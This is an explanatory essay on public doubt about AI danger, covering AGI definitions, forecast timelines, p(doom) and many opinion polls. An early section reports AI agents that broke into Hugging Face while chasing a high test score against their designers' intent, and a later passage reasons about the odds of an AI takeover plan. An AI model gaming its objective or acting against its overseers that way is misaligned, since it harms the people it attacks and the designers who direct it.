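# Public doubt about AI danger and the disagreement over when dangerous AI will arrive

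## What are people disagreeing about when they ask when AI will be dangerous?

Since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, researchers have argued about how capable AI will become, and how soon. The argument about whether it will endanger people is nearly as old and has lately become much more intense. In late 2026, some well-known researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe within a year or two, while others, along with many people outside the field, doubt that it will become dangerous in their lifetimes.

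People disagree about how fast AI is improving and how hard it is to control. Some of the apparent disagreement is confusion, because people use the same few words for different events and reduce a wide range of possible dates to a single year.

### What "dangerous" covers

Dangerous AI, broadly, is AI able to cause mass harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts against human intentions. Human extinction is a separate event that might or might not follow from such harm.

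Misuse needs a person who wants to do harm and an AI system that helps. The standard worry is biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 expert statement warning that AI's growing skill at tasks like pathogen design is lowering the expertise an attacker needs.

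AI can act against its makers' intentions without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues class this as a kind of malfunction and call the serious form "loss of control". Milder forms have already occurred. The AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a high test score over what their designers wanted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the same tendency in frontier models generally. The attack was a break-in that did not cause mass harm, so a person can accept that AI sometimes acts against its makers' intentions and still doubt that it will be dangerous in the sense used here.

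Extinction is a much higher threshold than disaster. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would be a disaster, but more than 99% of humanity would survive it. Someone who expects AI to contribute to such a pandemic may therefore hold the same view as someone who expects AI never to kill everyone, even though only the first sounds alarmed. Specialists also use the same words for different outcomes. In November 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people say humans will lose control as a euphemism for total extinction, while others mean something milder, such as people gradually losing influence. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the exchange.

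### AGI, high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence

Most forecasts put no date on a harm at all. They put a date on a capability, under one of three names.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all mental work. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Definitions have multiplied since. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the mental range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57% on that scale. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires a commercial system to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every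 mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in a definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), require a machine better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. The same forecaster could consistently give quite different dates for these last three definitions.

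Google DeepMind uses a series of levels, from "emerging" to "superhuman", instead of a single threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says these levels make it harder to change the standard after the fact, but notes that there is no agreed procedure for revising them.

Researchers have defined "high-level machine intelligence" differently in different surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They defined it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption." In an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom set an easier standard, machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Comparing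 the two surveys' dates to see how opinion has changed therefore means comparing forecasts of different events. Wording also matters within a single survey. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave even odds that machines would beat humans at all tasks by 2047, but gave the same odds for machines being able to take over all occupations only by 2116. The researchers could not explain the gap.

Superintelligence goes beyond both. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to spread the idea, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Some people expect it to follow quickly from AGI, because machines that can do AI research could build better machines, which could then do the same. This runaway process is usually called an intelligence explosion.

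These milestones all describe what a system can do, but harm also depends on what the system tends to do and who is using it. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues' ten-part scheme covers only abilities and leaves a system's "propensities", such as its willingness to take risks, to other tests. An AGI that reliably did what careful owners asked might run for decades without a disaster. The milestone of high-level machine intelligence, read literally, could be met when such a system became feasible, before anyone had built it.

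AI could also become dangerous before AGI arrives. Helping to make a pathogen takes a narrow set of skills, and AI's skills are uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues put it. Leading systems answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. A system with that weakness fails most definitions of AGI, but it might still be very useful to a terrorist. So even if AGI is a long way off, that is a weak reason to expect no harm from misuse. It is a better reason to expect no takeover by machines, since that seems to need much broader ability.

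### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability or event will arrive, properly expressed as probabilities spread over years. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100. These figures are cumulative, so they imply a 40% chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2045, a 30% chance that it arrives between 2045 and 2100, and a 20% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never.

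Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and an 80% chance by 2100. A reporter who wants one date will write "AGI in 2045", the forecaster's median year, though she thinks it equally likely that AGI won't have arrived by then. A campaigner can write "AGI possible by 2030", because a 10% chance is a real possibility. A sceptic can write "AGI may never come", because the remaining 20% may include some chance that it never arrives. The three could argue publicly about when AGI will arrive even though they are all accurately reporting the same forecast.

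The single year also doesn't show how unsure she is. If her probability is spread evenly within each period, the middle half of it runs from about 2036 to about 2091. The year also depends on the question. If someone asks her when AGI will come, assuming it comes by 2100, her answer is four years earlier than her median year, even though her view hasn't changed. She gives AGI an 80% chance of coming by 2100, and she reaches half of that, 40%, around 2041. The Forecasting Research Institute reports conditional years like this one, and readers can easily miss the condition in a headline.

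"Median year" can also mean the middle answer in a group. If five people answer 2029, 2031, 2045, 2090 and never, the group's median is 2045, even though only one of them gave that answer.

Surveys have to reduce all this to questions a busy respondent can answer. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each person, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. They gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the rest fixed probabilities and asked for years. For high-level machine intelligence, the fixed-years group's forecast reached a 50% chance at 34 years away, compared with 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group. Nobody knows which format gives the better forecast.

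Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they would be 10%, 50% and 90% confident that the machines would have arrived, and offered a box marked "never". For the 90% level 16.5% of respondents ticked it, but only 4.1% did for the 50% level, so ticking "never" for 90% usually didn't mean thinking the machines would not come. If the invented forecaster puts most of her last 20% on "never", she would write 2045 for 50% and tick "never" for 90%. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, which made the average dates somewhat earlier than respondents' overall opinion.

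People may also mean different events when they give a timeline. Zvi lists several: a system with particular abilities, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, an open takeover, and everyone's death. These events could be years apart or, on some views, months.

### How soon, and how badly

Public debate tends to merge the question of how soon powerful AI will arrive with the question of how badly it will go when it does. People who expect it soon sound more alarmed than people who expect it late, but the date alone doesn't justify either alarm or calm.

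The usual shorthand for an answer to the question of harm is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Suppose the invented forecaster thinks that AGI, if it arrives, has a 10% chance of ending in such a catastrophe. Her p(doom) from AGI that arrives by 2100 is then 80% of 10%, or 8%. A second forecaster might be 90% sure of AGI by 2035 and put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. He gets 1.8%. He expects AGI much sooner and worries much less. (The sum treats the chance of catastrophe as the same whenever AGI arrives. Plenty of people would dispute that, since a later arrival leaves more time to prepare.)

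People who quote a p(doom) often don't say whether it is conditional on powerful AI arriving, or by what date the catastrophe must happen. In the example, the same woman could honestly answer 10% or 8%. A p(doom) also excludes every harm short of catastrophe, so someone with a low p(doom) may still expect many deaths from misuse.

Müller and Bostrom asked two groups separately when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and the groups nearly agreed on the date but not on the danger. Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave a median year of 2048, and the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. Asked to assume that such machines would exist, the conference group gave an average probability of 18% to an "existential catastrophe", and the most-cited researchers gave 8%. The groups had only 43 and 29 people, so the exact size of the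 gap deserves little weight.

Crossing the two questions gives four positions.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, hold the *soon and bad* position. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that, if nobody deliberately slows down, 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team working without AI. Lifland has added that he is very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

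The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has long held the *soon and good* view. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he keeps to his old forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and expects people to merge with the technology and live longer, richer lives.

The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, roughly fit *late and good*. Their median year for AGI was 2047, assuming it comes before 2100, and 69.8% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The fit is imperfect because those 20 years end in 2046, so their optimism may be mostly about weaker systems.

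The *late and bad* view gets the least attention, though it is old. In 1972 the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists (results reprinted in Müller and Bostrom). Only 1% expected adult human-level machine intelligence within ten years, none expected it within five, and the most common answer was more than fifty years. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines called the risk negligible, but most of the rest called it substantial. Nearly all of those who called it substantial must have thought the danger was far away.

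Some people do not place themselves on the grid. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania says he sees AI as a normal technology and trusts market indicators over what people in the industry say. That view is about speed and scale, and it does not commit him to expecting a good outcome. Most positions are also a matter of degree. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

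### Time horizons and the state of AI in late 2026

Arguments about "soon" rely heavily on the time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can handle and does not directly measure harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in 2025 after timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving AI models the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on jobs that take a skilled person four hours. The model may finish such a job in minutes, and it may fail at a task that takes a person ten minutes. Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon, and many discussions use an 80% version. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of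 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

By December 2026 the newest leading models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, Mother Jones had described frontier models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, and formidable at hacking. An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Whether AI now speeds up its own development is in dispute. METR estimated that Anthropic's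 models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic blacked out most of the key evidence. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on everyday use inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI can finish in real research work are far shorter than benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is growing every month.

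## Do most people doubt that AI will become dangerous in their lifetimes?

In two surveys that asked about timing, most people doubted that AI would wipe out humanity or escape human control in their lifetimes. When pollsters don't ask about timing, most people seem to believe in the danger. In September 2026, for example, majorities in the United States and five other Western countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The same person can hold both views, thinking a disaster is possible but not expecting to live to see it.

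### Questions that name no date

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

That wording is easy to agree with because "could potentially" commits a respondent to very little and "concerned" has several meanings. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that has run its own polls, noted that people answering an earlier question on concern might have been reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of killing everyone could reasonably be very concerned and still think it probably won't happen.

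The British research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, asking them to rate the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Politico added these together and wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). "One day" sets no date, so it could mean 2030 or 2400. The largest group in the 63% saw a moderate risk, and people who see a moderate risk of something usually expect it not to happen. Without that group the share is 37%.

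Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 55% to 65% of people across these five countries and the United States saw at least a moderate risk, and 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reports 62.3% for France, almost the same as for the United States, with only Germans and Spaniards clearly less worried. The timing may have raised all these numbers, because current and former employees of Anthropic had just made headlines by warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown.

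Concern in the United States has grown mostly on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Public First asked a different question and found a smaller gap, with 72% of left-leaning voters and 61% of right-leaning voters seeing at least a moderate risk.

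In April 2023, YouGov found 46% of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race, 27 points below Quinnipiac's 73%. Much of that difference probably comes from Quinnipiac's softer wording or its sample, rather than from a rise in concern. YouGov's 2026 figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, so its overall figure for that year can hardly be close to 73%.

Poll results also depend on whether the question says "could" or "likely". In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). A month earlier, only 44% of YouGov's respondents said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would end the human race.

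Even polls that use the word "likely" have produced different results. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that 47.9% of Americans in mid-2023 agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". In a 2025 poll reported by Android Central, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A poll by the magazine The Argument put the figure at only 27% in early June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

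I's hard to believe that the share really halved in about a year.

People tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out, which probably inflates the 47.9%. The Argument also polled registered voters, who are older than adults in general, and older Americans worry less about AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Ready Research's database of poll questions, *AI Public Opinion Polling*, has a similar spread, with 54% agreement on questions about concern over extinction and 28.2% on questions about the perceived risk of it, though it has only eight such questions in all.

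### Questions that name a date

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years, and how likely within 50. After the researchers adjusted the results to match the population, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. Most people thought it at most slightly likely, and the most common answer was "not at all likely".

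The sample and the answer scale were the same for both periods, so the rise from 9% to 22% is a fairly good measure of the effect of asking about a longer period. The comparison with YouGov's 44% from the same month, for a question that gave no time period, is less reliable because YouGov used a different panel and counted "somewhat likely" answers where Rethink Priorities counted "moderately likely" ones.

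Still, Rethink Priorities suspected that some of YouGov's respondents had the very distant future in mind, and YouGov's own data support this. Before bringing up AI, YouGov asked how likely the human race was to end from any cause. Within ten years, 18% thought this at least somewhat likely, compared with 51% within a thousand years. Extinction by AI within ten years is one way of going extinct within ten years, so if people answered consistently, at most 18% thought AI likely to do it that soon. At least 26 points of the 44% must then have come from people thinking of a later time. (People weren't perfectly consistent. Slightly more of them were concerned about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending at all.)

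Most living adults have less than fifty years left, so the 22% figure for extinction within fifty years, if anything, overstates how many Americans in 2023 thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction in their own lifetimes. Some respondents may have hidden this belief for fear of sounding unhinged. To check, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. People could have been under-reporting their own belief or overestimating other people's alarm.

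These figures are more than three years old, and a lot has happened in AI since. Some newer polls specify a time period but ask about outcomes milder than mass harm. Gallup (2026), for example, found that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade.

Researchers can also gauge whether people expect AI to become dangerous in their lifetimes by asking whether it may harm them personally. In a 2023 survey of Americans by Anthis and colleagues, 74.7% agreed that AI may be harmful to future generations, 70.4% that it may be harmful to people in the United States, and 58.7% that it may be harmful to "me personally". At least 16% therefore saw a possible danger to later generations but not to themselves. The share who saw a possible danger to themselves had risen from 50.7% in 2021, so people were beginning to see the danger as closer even before the events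 of 2026. However, "may be harmful" is a low bar, since it could include a scam or a lost job.

### What Swedes expected in 2024

For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), the Umeå University sociologists Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey online or on paper, and 1,026 did so between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI development would lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control", and asked those who said it would to choose the period when it would happen. They also asked a parallel question about computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans.

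| When Swedes expected it | Uncontrollable superintelligence | AI doing all jobs as well as humans |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| In 6 to 10 years | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| In 11 to 20 years | 13.7% | 9.8% |
| In more than 20 years | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Never | 66.1% | 71.6% |

About 23% of those who answered expected uncontrollable superintelligence within 20 years, 11% expected it later, and two-thirds did not expect it at all. Only some of the 11% will still be alive when they expect it to arrive, so between 66% and 77% doubted that they would live to see it.

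The researchers used the label "never" for respondents who ticked a box saying that AI "will not lead to" uncontrollable superintelligence. The only other option was that it will, with no box for "don't know". A person who gave it a 30% chance would probably have ticked "will not", as would many people who had never thought about it. Another 89 people gave no usable answer, and if all of them were undecided, the share saying "never" falls from 66% to about 60%.

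Three in four of the people invited did not take part, and Fors Connolly and colleagues warn that those who did may have differed from the rest in how much they knew or cared about AI. More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job as well as humans, although the first sounds harder to build. Perhaps they pictured a highly intelligent machine that couldn't do physical work such as plumbing. Or perhaps many of them were guessing, since the researchers say it is unclear how informed the answers were.

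Few of the Swedish doubters also doubted AI's benefits. Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped respondents by their patterns of answers. The largest group, with 47% of respondents, was optimistic. Nearly everyone in it expected major medical breakthroughs, but only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. A second group, with 42% of respondents, expected both medical advances and serious harm, and 65% of its members expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% of respondents doubted most of the benefits and most of the harms.

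### Why American surveys give such early dates

Americans seem to expect advanced AI far sooner. Between May and July 2023, Anthis and colleagues asked 1,099 American adults how many years away various kinds of AI were. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for superintelligence. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes an earlier survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which 2,000 Americans gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. Zhang and Dafoe defined this as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

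Part of the conflict with the Swedish results comes from how "never" answers were treated. Anthis and colleagues excluded everyone who answered "never" before calculating their medians, so the medians describe only people who think the event will happen. If a tenth of respondents said superintelligence would never come, 45% of the whole sample expected it within five years, but if two-thirds said so, as in Sweden, only 17% did.

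The share of people who say "never" also depends on how researchers ask the question. Anthis and colleagues asked how many years away sentient AI was, and 10.0% of respondents said it would never exist. In the same survey, they asked whether AI could ever be sentient and offered "not sure" as an answer. To that question, 23.8% said no and 38.0% were not sure. Many people who name a year when asked for one evidently have no settled view.

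Leaving out "never" answers can't fully explain the difference. Without those answers, the Swedish median for uncontrollable superintelligence is about 15 years, three times the American figure. The word "uncontrollable" must account for some of the remaining gap. Among the Americans in the same survey, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. Those people could expect superintelligence in five years and still answer "will not" to the Swedish question.

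Zhang and Dafoe instead asked for the probability that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the median answers were 54%, 70% and 88%. People who thought it would never exist could enter very low numbers, but few did. At least three-quarters gave it a 70% chance or better within 50 years. The researchers got the date of 2026 by averaging fitted curves, as Grace and colleagues did. Curves of that type always reach 100% eventually, so they turn even a firm "never" into "very late". That probably didn't move the date much, since there were so few low answers.

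Most Americans in 2018 thought machines would very probably outperform the typical person at nearly everything within 50 years, while 72% of Swedes in 2024 said AI would never do all jobs as well as humans. I doubt that opinion in the two countries differs nearly that much.

I think the most likely explanation is the form of the question. People without a firm opinion often choose a number near the middle of a percentage scale, which may partly explain the figure of 54% within ten years. The same people may just say no to a yes-or-no question about AI doing "all types of jobs". The mention of jobs matters too. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their wording resembles Grace and colleagues' question about all occupations, for which AI researchers gave much later dates than for the question about all tasks.

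Country probably matters less. In Public First's six-country poll, the gap between the most and least worried countries was only ten points, though the poll did not include Sweden. But on some questions, people in English-speaking countries tend to be more pessimistic about AI than western Europeans. YouGov found that Britons and Australians were the most likely of the nationalities it surveyed to think AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, at 66%. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of mostly American and British polls, warns against assuming that its findings hold elsewhere.

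Anthis and colleagues also recruited differently, using commercial panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys, while the Swedish researchers drew names at random and sent paper forms. Panel members probably use AI more than average. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. A survey that over-represents AI users may therefore overestimate how many people take the danger seriously.

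An American who expected AGI by 2025 could still doubt that it would be dangerous. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, three times the share who thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. Nearly half expected AI to do more good than harm.

### Believing in the danger without making it a priority

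People who think AI is likely to end humanity seldom treat it as an urgent political issue. The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. According to Jain, the magazine's director of political data, 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

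About 2% of voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and ranked it among their top two issues. Another 4% ranked it that highly without thinking extinction likely, presumably because they had jobs or something else in mind. About 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes such small figures imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to rank AI as a top issue.

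The missing date may again be one reason, since a voter who thinks extinction is likely in two hundred years has good reason to rank the cost of living higher. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives, and he expects opinion to move quickly if they do. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

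Worry was also low in 2023, when Rethink Priorities found that some 72% of Americans worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little strong evidence that prominent warnings about extinction have made the public more interested in regulating AI, partly because people avoid reminders of death.

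Other measures of priority give much higher numbers. GZERO Media (2026) reports a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. In Anthis and colleagues' survey, 72.4% of the Americans agreed that AI safety is "one of the most important issues in the world today". The Argument's 6% is the better guide to how people might vote, because its respondents could choose only two issues, while people can agree that any number of issues are important.

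Voters can expect an AI catastrophe and still rank it below inflation, so a low ranking doesn't show that they doubt the danger or oppose rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But the gap between belief and priority does suggest that many people are not firm in their belief and might give a different answer to a slightly different question.

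### How many people are doubters?

The share of doubters can be anywhere from a tenth to over three-quarters, depending on the question.

| Source | Question | Where and when | Share who doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | AI ending the human race, no date | US, April 2023 | 10% called it impossible |
| Quinnipiac University | Concern that AI could threaten human survival, no date | US, September 2026 | 25% were not concerned |
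| IRTAFAX | Risk of AI destroying humanity, no date | Six countries, September 2026 | 22% to 33% saw very low risk or none |
| Anthis and colleagues | AI "may be harmful" to me personally | US, 2023 | 41% did not agree |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Sweden, 2024 | 66% said never, 77% never or beyond 20 years |
| Rethink Priorities | Extinction by AI within 50 years | US, April 2023 | 78% did not think it even moderately likely |

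The last two rows are the relevant ones for extinction or loss of control within a lifetime, and they suggest that between two-thirds and four-fifths of people are doubters. The two figures come from different countries and different questions, so they may be close partly by chance. "Doubter" is also a loose label for some of these people, because an American who called extinction "slightly likely" in 2023 had not ruled it out.

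Opinion has probably shifted since then, but only a large shift would overturn the majority. Even if the 22% of Americans who thought extinction within 50 years was at least moderately likely had grown by 19 points, the full rise that YouGov found among liberals, they would still be a minority, at 41%.

The case that most people doubt AI will become dangerous in their lifetimes is much weaker if danger means mass harm more broadly, including people using AI to kill on a large scale. Neither of those two questions covers misuse that stops short of extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Half of Americans told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, that advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it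 without proper safeguards. That question was conditional and gave no date, but together with the 58.7% who thought AI might harm them personally, the result makes me doubt that most Americans would rule out serious harm from AI in their lifetimes.

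## What leads people to expect no danger in their lifetimes?

Some proposed causes of this doubt are errors, and others are sensible inferences from limited evidence. Researchers have tested only a few of them on beliefs about AI. The rest come from studies of loans, epidemics and people's reactions to smoke filling a room.

### The reasons doubters give

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and why. The wording came from a public statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 31.2% who disagreed, a little over 300 people judging from the percentages. One explanation could contain several reasons.

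| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | A typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change or nuclear war is more pressing |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI may do harm, but it won't kill everyone |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI isn't advanced enough to worry about |
| Control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
| Benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace AI |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI has no consciousness or emotions |
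| Science fiction | 2.9% | Worried people have watched too many films |

Many of these people were objecting to the comparison with nuclear war, and someone can think nuclear war is worse while still expecting AI to become dangerous by 2050. The "Not yet" answers come closest to doubting that AI will become dangerous within a lifetime, but their timescales vary widely. One respondent ruled out an extinction-level threat for the next century, while another thought AI might deserve concern "in a few years".

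Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people treated AI's present weakness as reason enough not to worry. That conclusion requires further assumptions, such as that AI will stay weak for a long time, or that people will have time to react once it becomes stronger. Respondents may have made those assumptions without writing them down. People also tend to give whichever reason sounds best, so their answers are more useful for identifying possible causes than for measuring how much each one matters.

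### AI as one more technology

Gallup asked American adults in 2025 to choose between two descriptions of AI. *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* reports that 49% called it "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use for their benefit, and 49% called it very different from earlier technologies and a threat to people and society.

People who have watched society adapt to the computer, the internet and the smartphone can reasonably expect it to adapt to AI too. How reassuring this is depends on which technologies they compare AI to. Getting used to the telephone didn't make nuclear weapons safe, and AI agents can now carry out long tasks on their own, which telephones and smartphones can't do.

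Gallup's question ties novelty to harm, so it has no suitable answer for a person who thinks AI is unlike anything before it and will be wonderful. People who chose "just the latest" may still expect AI to have a major effect. In the same survey, 56% expected AI to change society more than the internet did, so at least 5% of respondents must have held that view and also chosen "just the latest". The true overlap is probably much larger.

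People who use AI often are more likely to see it as ordinary than people who don't. Among daily users of generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), 71% told Gallup that AI was just another advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for June and July 2026. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years. Among those who hadn't used it at all, 54% did.

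Gallup suggests that acceptance of AI may grow as more people use it. But people who already like AI are more likely to start using it, and neither survey separates the two effects. In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users were more concerned than non-users about AI ending humanity. Age may explain part of this difference, since young adults use AI most and also worried most about extinction. Or perhaps using AI makes people comfortable with its everyday effects without reassuring them about catastrophe.

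### Judging AI by its mistakes

One of Rethink Priorities' respondents wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages ...". Another thought that hallucinations (false statements that a chatbot presents as fact) would probably keep AI from ever being in a position to cause extinction.

Beyond such comments, there is little direct evidence that bad experiences with AI cause doubt about its dangers. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters in early 2026, 53% did not find AI useful in their daily lives, and 47% were not concerned that it would eventually take control of humans. Voters in households earning under $50,000 were among the least likely to find AI useful but among the most likely to fear that it would take control. These group averages don't support the idea that people dismiss the danger because AI is no use to them, though the pattern among individuals could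 be different.

An assistant's failures at dictation are good evidence about that assistant, but weak evidence about the best systems of the same year and even weaker evidence about those of 2045. AI's skills are also so uneven that a model that makes a silly mistake on an easy task may still do well on a hard one.

Unreliability does make some kinds of danger less likely, though. Suppose an AI takeover required 100 steps to all go right, and an AI system got each step right 95% of the time. It would complete the plan about 0.6% of the time if it had no way to notice and fix its errors. Someone who expects AI to stay that unreliable has a decent reason to doubt a takeover. Unreliability offers less protection against misuse, because a human attacker can check the AI's work and try again.

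### Distrust of AI companies

AI companies need investors, and investors pay more for a technology that will transform the world than for a useful office tool. Even a warning that a product might end humanity can make the product seem impressive. A person who reasons this way will discount the companies' claims about AI's power, including their warnings about its dangers.

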